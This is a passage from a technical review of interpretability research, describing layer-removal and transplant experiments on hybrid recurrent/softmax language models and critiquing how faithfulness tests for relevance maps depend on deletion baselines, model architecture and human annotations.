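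To find where retrieval happens, Zeng and colleagues cut off the network after each layer in turn and sent the vector from the last remaining layer straight to the output. In Qwen3.5-9B, retrieval stayed at chance until they kept layer 19 (counting from zero), a softmax layer they call the reader. It then jumped to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the full model's score. Scores on general-knowledge tests instead rose gradually with depth.

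Next, they removed or transplanted whole blocks, meaning runs of recurrent layers with no softmax layer in between. Qwen3.5-9B has eight such blocks of three layers each. To remove a block, they set the outputs of its recurrent layers to zero at every position and kept the rest of the network.

#### The Encode block

Removing the first block lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, even though every softmax layer was still in place. Removing only the block's first layer lowered accuracy to 0.05. Further experiments showed that the block's role is much simpler than retrieval.

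Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with a fixed linear transformation of each token, which can't move information between tokens. Accuracy returned to 1.00. In this task, the block apparently only has to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use, so the researchers call it the Encode block. It does more in ordinary text, where replacing it raised the model's perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

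#### The Address block

The block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, has a different role. Without it, the weight that the reader put on the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, below the 0.125 that an even split among eight pairs would give. But accuracy stayed at 1.00, and two later softmax layers, 23 and 27, still retrieved the answer. The right value's lead over a competing one fell by about half, from 23.8 to 11.6, in the scores the model computes before the final softmax.

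The transplant experiment showed that this block normally controls the answer, although it would look dispensable judged by accuracy alone. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, for example one about banana and one about ginger. They copied the block's output at the last token of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. In 99 per cent of pairs, the model then gave banana's value, although the question was still about ginger. The reader's weight also moved to the banana pair. Transplanting any other block's output never changed the answer in this way.

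They call this the Address block because it gives the softmax layer the equivalent of an address to look up. It could do this by changing either the reader's query or the keys of the dictionary entries. To separate the two, they computed the query without the Address block but kept the original keys, and then did the reverse.

With nothing altered, the right pair got about 230 times as much weight as a typical other pair. With the query altered, it got only about four times as much and had the largest weight in about half of the prompts. With the keys altered, it still got about 120 times as much and always had the largest weight. The Address block therefore mainly determines the query.

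The information about which key to look up is in the block's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the three layers' states from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own last token. This redirected 99 per cent of the answers. Replacing the block's input at the last token had no effect, and neither did copying the states of two earlier blocks.

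Testing one layer at a time can miss an effect that appears when several layers are transplanted together. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting a single layer of the Address block never changed the answer, but transplanting all three layers together almost always did.

#### The same computation in two architectures

Zeng and colleagues also moved Address blocks between models, using fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors. Granite 4.0-H 1B scored 0.01 without its Address block and 0.92 with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, even though Granite uses Mamba-2 and Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet. With the inserted block's recurrent layers switched off, the score was 0.28, so the linear maps and the other parts of the block alone can't account for the recovery.

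In the larger pair, the swap worked well in only one direction. Granite 4.0-H 7B reached 0.94 with Qwen's block in place of its own two Address blocks. In the reverse swap, Qwen3.5-9B reached only 0.46, compared with 0.75 with its own block under the same conditions and 0.35 with no Address block. The two architectures seem to build queries in a similar way, but not every Address block can replace another.

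### What changes in larger models

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant experiments on six Qwen3.5 models. The next table gives the results of removing or transplanting all of a model's Address blocks together. The figures for the 9B model differ slightly from those above because they are averages over the three prompt formats.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
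|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 0.41 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 0.94 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 0.92 | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 1.00 | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one Address block guides three readers, because the first reader influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. In the 27B model, for example, three blocks together guide the readers at layers 39 and 43, and redirecting the readers at layers 51 and 59 takes two more.

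Larger models don't always tolerate removal better. The 27B model lost no accuracy, while accuracy fell to 0.34 in the 35B model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token. With only one model of each kind at this size, it's unclear whether that design explains the difference.

### Reading the softmax maps that remain

A hybrid's softmax maps are easy to compute and read, and the dictionary experiments suggest that they are useful for finding which entry a lookup retrieved. When Qwen3.5-9B answers "wood", the reader's map has most of its weight on mango=wood. When a transplant redirects the answer, the weight moves to the new answer's entry.

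The reader's map doesn't show what set the query. In the question "What is the value of mango?", the word "mango" decides which pair the reader selects, but its influence passes through the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18, so the weight on "mango" in the map doesn't measure that influence. In a pure transformer, earlier layers also build the query, but they have softmax maps to inspect. In a hybrid, explaining the query requires implied maps or a backward method such as DeltaTrace from Liang and colleagues.

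Relying on one layer's map is also risky. With the Address block removed, layer 19 put only 6 per cent of its weight on the right pair. Anyone reading only that layer's map would think the model had ignored the evidence, even though the answer was right every time. Layers 23 and 27 also look up the pair, even in an intact model, so a strong peak at layer 19 doesn't mean that the answer depends on that layer. Comparing the maps of all the softmax layers reduces this problem but can't show which lookups the model could do without.

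Recurrent layers seem to help create attention sinks, which further complicate the maps. Su and colleagues studied massive activations, a few entries in a token's vector that are far larger than the rest and often occur at sinks. In hybrids with one softmax layer in twelve, the sink token's largest activation in each stretch of recurrent layers came immediately before the next softmax layer in at least 99.4 per cent of cases. In their account, the model produces the large values just before the softmax layer, uses them in that layer to form a sink, and then cancels them.

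Setting only the four largest of these values to zero at the input of each softmax layer lowered average accuracy by 22 to 64 per cent across six Gated DeltaNet hybrids. A hybrid can therefore depend heavily on the vectors that produce its sinks, even though a sink's weight is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

### Image questions in a hybrid

*Just MLPs* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight softmax layers and can answer questions about pictures. The image tokens come before the question, so their information can reach the text through the recurrent states or through softmax attention, and the experiments separate these two routes.

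To block the recurrent route, they let each Gated DeltaNet layer process the image as usual, then reset its state to what it had been just before the image. This erased everything the layer had written to its state about the image before it began processing the question. Doing this in all 24 layers had only a limited effect on accuracy.

Preventing the text tokens from attending to the image tokens blocks the softmax route. Blocking it in just two softmax layers, 11 and 15, greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of image questions. Blocking it in the other six softmax layers together reduced accuracy much less. For these questions, the maps of layers 11 and 15 should therefore be the most useful to inspect.

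The dictionary task relies on different layers. In the same model, Zeng and colleagues found that layers 19, 23 and 27 looked up the dictionary entries, and all three are among the six whose blocking had less effect on image questions. The softmax layers worth reading thus depend on the task, and a layer identified with one kind of prompt may be a poor choice for another.

This kind of concentration also occurs outside hybrids. In Qwen3-VL-4B, which uses softmax attention throughout, blocking ten middle layers lowered the score on questions about real-world photographs from 71.2 to 45.9, about as much as blocking every layer did (46.1). Blocking the last ten layers left the score at 71.1.

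In the image experiment, Lei and colleagues reset the recurrent state only after the whole image, so the recurrent layers could still mix information between image patches before the softmax layers read them. The recurrent layers could also process the question and help build the queries, as they do in the dictionary task.

### Why these experiments can't replace a relevance map

A causal experiment measures the effect of changing a chosen part of the model, such as a block or a link, and doesn't produce a score for every token in the input. Qwen3.5-9B has eight recurrent blocks, so patching each block at every position of a 1,000-token prompt would take 8,000 runs and would still miss effects that require changing several positions together.

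The experiments also depend on matched prompts. Zeng and colleagues knew which pair contained the answer, and their two prompts had the same length and differed only in the key that the question named. A user asking why a model gave its answer about a long contract has no such second prompt. Copying a recurrent state is then especially hard to interpret, because the state combines information from all earlier tokens. If two contracts differ in many places, the user can't tell which difference changed the answer.

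Most of the evidence comes from short factual sentences, small dictionaries and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results varied with the format even in the dictionary task, where removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 1.00 in two formats but lowered it to 0.76 when the value came before the key. A long reasoning task may use several lookups that depend on one another's results, which could make the division of work between recurrent and softmax layers less clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists how to trace causal effects across state updates as one of the questions that earlier research on transformers did not address.

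## How far can the tests of relevance maps be trusted?

The usual tests can show that a relevance map is better than a random one, and they can compare two maps of the same model. They give much weaker evidence that a Mamba or linear-attention model is as easy to explain as a transformer. Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted tokens and on how the model reacts to gaps. Segmentation and recall scores test faithfulness only if the model used the parts that people labelled.

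### What replaces a deleted token

When a test deletes part of the input and puts a black square or an end-of-text token in its place, the output can change because the input looks strange rather than because information is missing.

The replacement can also change which map scores best, even for a simple linear model. Suppose the model computes −3x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are −1 and 5, so the output is 8. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best map ranks x₂ first. Some tests instead add random noise between 0 and 1. On average, this lowers the output by 1.5 for x₁ and raises it by 0.5 for x₂, so the best map now ranks x₁ first. Gradient × input gives the first ranking, and the size of the gradient alone gives the second. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best method for linear models depends on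 the replacement.

They also scored more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly across 11 replacements. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. A map can therefore score well on insertion by quickly making a strange image recognisable. Filling the gaps with generated content doesn't solve the problem either. If a model recognises huskies by the snow around them, an image generator will probably fill the deleted background with more snow.

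The same problem arises when testing maps from language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20 per cent of tokens that a map ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They counted how many of 50 random selections of the same size preserved less of the prediction. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, its attention map beat 86.4 per cent of random selections with deletion but only 42.6 per cent with replacement. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, the evidence is much stronger because the two methods gave nearly the same result, 77.3 and 77.5 per cent.

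In medical images, a poor replacement for deleted patches can hide nearly all the differences between maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches in four ways, including attention masking, which prevents the model from using a patch at all. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM all combine gradients for a chosen class with the model's activations or attention weights.

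| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans, and deleting random patches with them did almost as much damage as deleting the highlighted ones, so the test failed to separate good maps from random ones. The evidence is weaker for Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The two best methods did change order, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The study covers only 116 test scans and a classifier with 57 per cent accuracy.

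Comparing plain attention rollout with Grad-CAM is unfair because rollout gives the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM gives a different map for each. With attention masking, rollout scored 0.413, well behind Grad-CAM's 0.336 (lower is better). When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened to 0.475. Some of the advantage of gradient methods over attention maps may therefore come from using the class, although the averaging also changed how Grad-CAM treats negative gradients.

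Researchers have tried less disruptive ways to delete text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes a test that hides tokens through the attention mask, which leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) builds on a test that masks token vectors at random, with probabilities based on the tokens' relevance scores.

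A recurrent layer has no attention mask. In Gated DeltaNet, setting a token's write gate to 0 and its decay factor to 1 would leave the state unchanged, as if the token were absent. But the layer's convolution would already have passed some of the token's information to its neighbours, so the program would have to block that route too.

### Comparing maps from different architectures

Suppose two image models both have perfectly faithful maps. One recognises dogs by the face alone, and the other uses the face, the body and the background. Deleting the face ruins the first model's prediction but not the second's, so the first gets a better deletion score even though the maps are equally faithful.

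A model's confidence also affects the deletion test. Suppose deleting the top patch cuts a two-class model's score lead for the right class from 4 to 2, which lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.88. If all the model's final scores are halved, the same deletion cuts the lead from 2 to 1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The deletion curve changes although the predicted class and the map's ranking stay the same. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, therefore consider the usual deletion test unsuitable for comparing models.

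Architectures also differ in how they handle deleted parts of an image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that a convolutional network needs a complete image, so a tester has to paint over the deleted region, while a vision transformer can drop those tokens. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ResNet-50 misclassified masked images that vision transformers still classified correctly with the masked tokens removed.

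These problems weaken the claim that Vision Mamba's maps are better than a transformer's. Zimerman and colleagues measured accuracy instead of probability, which avoids the confidence problem. Vision Mamba also did better when they deleted the least relevant pixels first, so it can't simply be more fragile. But it may rely on a smaller part of each image, like the model that uses only the dog's face.

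Hesse and colleagues propose a score that allows fairer comparisons. They divide an image into 16 patches, delete one at a time and record how much the class score drops. A map's score is the rank correlation between these drops and the relevance the map gives each patch, so halving the model's final scores has no effect. They first fine-tune the model on images, half of which have a missing patch, so that the gaps are familiar. After this, the ranking of methods hardly depended on what replaced the deleted patch. The rankings with black patches had a rank correlation of 0.99 with those for random patches and 0.96 with those for blurred ones.

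The best general-purpose method scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easier to explain, reached 0.80 with its own maps. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, than on a vision transformer. The test can't show which part of an architecture causes such a difference. It also misses evidence that appears in two patches, because it never removes both together.

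To separate the model from the map, researchers could train a transformer and a Mamba model on the same data to similar accuracy, then apply one method to both, such as deleting each patch in turn. They could also put every deletion score on a scale set by the model itself:

adjusted score = (D_random − D_map) / (D_random − D_best)

D is the area under the deletion curve, measured for a random order, the map's order, and the best order that a slow search can find. Suppose these areas are 40, 15 and 10 for the Mamba model, and 50, 20 and 18 for the transformer. The Mamba map has the better raw score, since 15 is lower than 20. But its adjusted score is (40 − 15)/(40 − 10) = 0.83, while the transformer's is (50 − 20)/(50 − 18) = 0.94, so the transformer's map comes closer to the best order found for its own model.

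The two models would match even more closely if one were converted from the other. Researchers would convert a copy of a softmax model into a linear one, give the original the same extra training, and test both models' maps on both models. If the linear map ranks patches for the linear model as well as the softmax map does for the softmax model, conversion has kept the map useful. If the softmax map predicts the linear model's behaviour better than the linear model's own map does, the new map has lost useful information. Deleting single patches in both models would show whether conversion also changed which patches the model relies on.

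### When people provide the answer key

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50 models that classify three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They measured both the faithfulness of the models' relevance maps and the maps' overlap with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. They compared ordinary training with a method that rewards a model when flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Neither method used the outlines during training.

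| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of relevance inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |

The maps overlapped the tumours more, but the faithfulness measures did not all improve. The changes in insertion and deletion scores are no larger than the typical variation between the five test groups, so they don't show that faithfulness got worse. The two models also have different parameters, so even these deletion scores partly reflect differences between the models rather than the maps.

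For pituitary tumours, both models were right more than 94 per cent of the time, although less than 6 per cent of the relevance fell inside the tumour. The low overlap could accurately reflect what the models used. Earlier work on this dataset found that the tumour type can be predicted without the tumour, from the anatomy in view and the slices that people selected.

The training method in *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) improved both overlap and faithfulness. It rewards relevance inside an object's outline and penalizes relevance outside it. On pet photographs, a vision transformer trained this way reached an overlap of 80.2 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for a version guided by rough regions from another model. The paper also reports a gain of more than 35 per cent in faithfulness over recent work. Training on outlines may change what a model uses, but high overlap with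 those outlines then mostly shows that the training worked. Similarly, *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion, so the method's scores on those two tests are not independent evidence.

For text, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a map's faithfulness and its agreement with words that people had marked (below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models). With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation.

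Evidence recall has the same weakness when the model might be able to answer without the evidence. HotpotQA's questions are about real people and events, so a model may have learned an answer in training. A method can also find the right passage without examining the model, as the text-similarity search did in the customer-service test.

The same method can do well on recall and badly on deletion. In the HotpotQA tests by Liang and colleagues, AttnLRP had the highest recall of seven methods and the worst deletion score. The recall test used a ranking of whole sentences and the deletion test used a ranking of single tokens, which may explain part of the conflict.

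### Mamba maps and human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, from October 2026, compares relevance maps with records of where people looked. It uses three datasets:

- photographs of 200 bird species, viewed by 25 people with no bird expertise
- 1,083 chest X-rays, viewed by one radiologist
- 120 pictures of faces, viewed by 20 people

The models were ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and Vision Mamba. Each architecture had its own attribution method, or three methods for ResNet-50. The study rescaled every relevance map and gaze map to a total of 1, then compared them in three ways. Jensen–Shannon similarity and chi-square similarity both measure how much two distributions overlap, with a maximum of 1. Pearson correlation measures whether the maps rise and fall in the same places. These are some of the results for the X-rays:

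| Model and method | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 78.5% |
| ViT, relevance propagation | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 81.3% |
| ViT with frozen layers, relevance propagation | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 | 73.8% |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 63.6% |

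Vision Mamba's maps overlapped the radiologist's gaze the most but had almost no correlation with it. According to the paper, this is because the maps cover the right region but distribute relevance differently within it. That explanation is unlikely if the region is small, because two maps that are both high in one small region and low elsewhere would still correlate.

A more likely explanation is that both maps are broad and fairly flat. Suppose the gaze shares of four regions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a nearly uniform relevance map gives them 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26. The chi-square similarity is 0.89 and the correlation is exactly zero, much like the Mamba result. The study's tables include no uniform or random map, so they can't rule this out. The reported Jensen–Shannon figure is also too low for the paper's formula, since a chi-square similarity of 0.87 implies a figure of at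 least 0.94. The software may have used the square root of the divergence.

The choice of relevance-map method changes the results about as much as the choice of architecture. On the same ResNet-50, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised the chi-square similarity from 0.27 to 0.73. The paper describes a version of MambaLRP that gives the gate no relevance, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that this rule did clearly worse than splitting relevance equally.

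Training also affects the results. The two ViTs share an architecture and an attribution method, but freezing most of one model's layers raised its overlap with gaze and removed the correlation. According to the paper, Vision Mamba also had nearly all its parameters frozen, so its unusual result may come partly from training.

The pattern did not extend to the other datasets. Vision Mamba's chi-square similarity, which has a minimum of −1, was −0.36 for birds and −0.28 for faces, and its correlations were 0.13 and −0.11. These figures measure agreement with people under particular methods and training, so they are poor evidence about whether Mamba's maps are faithful, especially on X-rays, where the model was wrong more than a third of the time.

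### What the tests can establish

Comparing a map with random selections of tokens can reveal that it contains no useful information about the model. In Basu and Chakraborty's token-deletion tests, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than the typical random selection, and 14 of those 18 used gradient maps. Nine of the 18 were close to ties, beating between 45 and 50 per cent of random selections, but a gradient map for GPT-2 beat only 29.5 per cent.

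Without a random-deletion control, a bad map can look good because deleting almost anything harms the output. In a related test on written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty removed the steps that a method rated as important. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judging film reviews, the chosen steps scored 0.86 on a standard measure, which would usually count as strong evidence of faithfulness. Yet they beat only 20 per cent of random selections.

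Causal checks can establish that a particular item affected the answer. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a model without attention that stores facts in a separate memory. For each correct byte of an answer, a program erased each stored fact in turn and measured how much the byte's score fell. The score always fell most when the program erased the correct source. In at least 95 per cent of cases, the model would not have produced the byte without the memory. The results are an unusually reliable reference for testing other maps, but an ordinary Gated DeltaNet state has no list of separate facts to erase.

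Planted evidence allows a similar check in ordinary models. If a prompt contains mango=wood and the answer changes when the experimenter replaces "wood" with "steel", the model must have used that value. Recall on such prompts therefore tests faithfulness as well as plausibility, at least for the tokens that supply the answer. A harder test could use a model trained to rely on a cue that no person would highlight, such as a reviewer's name. A map that was merely plausible would then fail.

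For delta-rule models, a useful test would include a correction in the prompt. The prompt could give mango=wood, then mango=steel, and ask for mango's value. If deleting the second pair changes the answer from "steel" to "wood", the experimenter knows that the second pair replaced the first, so the two matter in different ways. A good map should give "steel" positive relevance for the answer "steel". It should not show "wood" as support for that answer just because the model read it.
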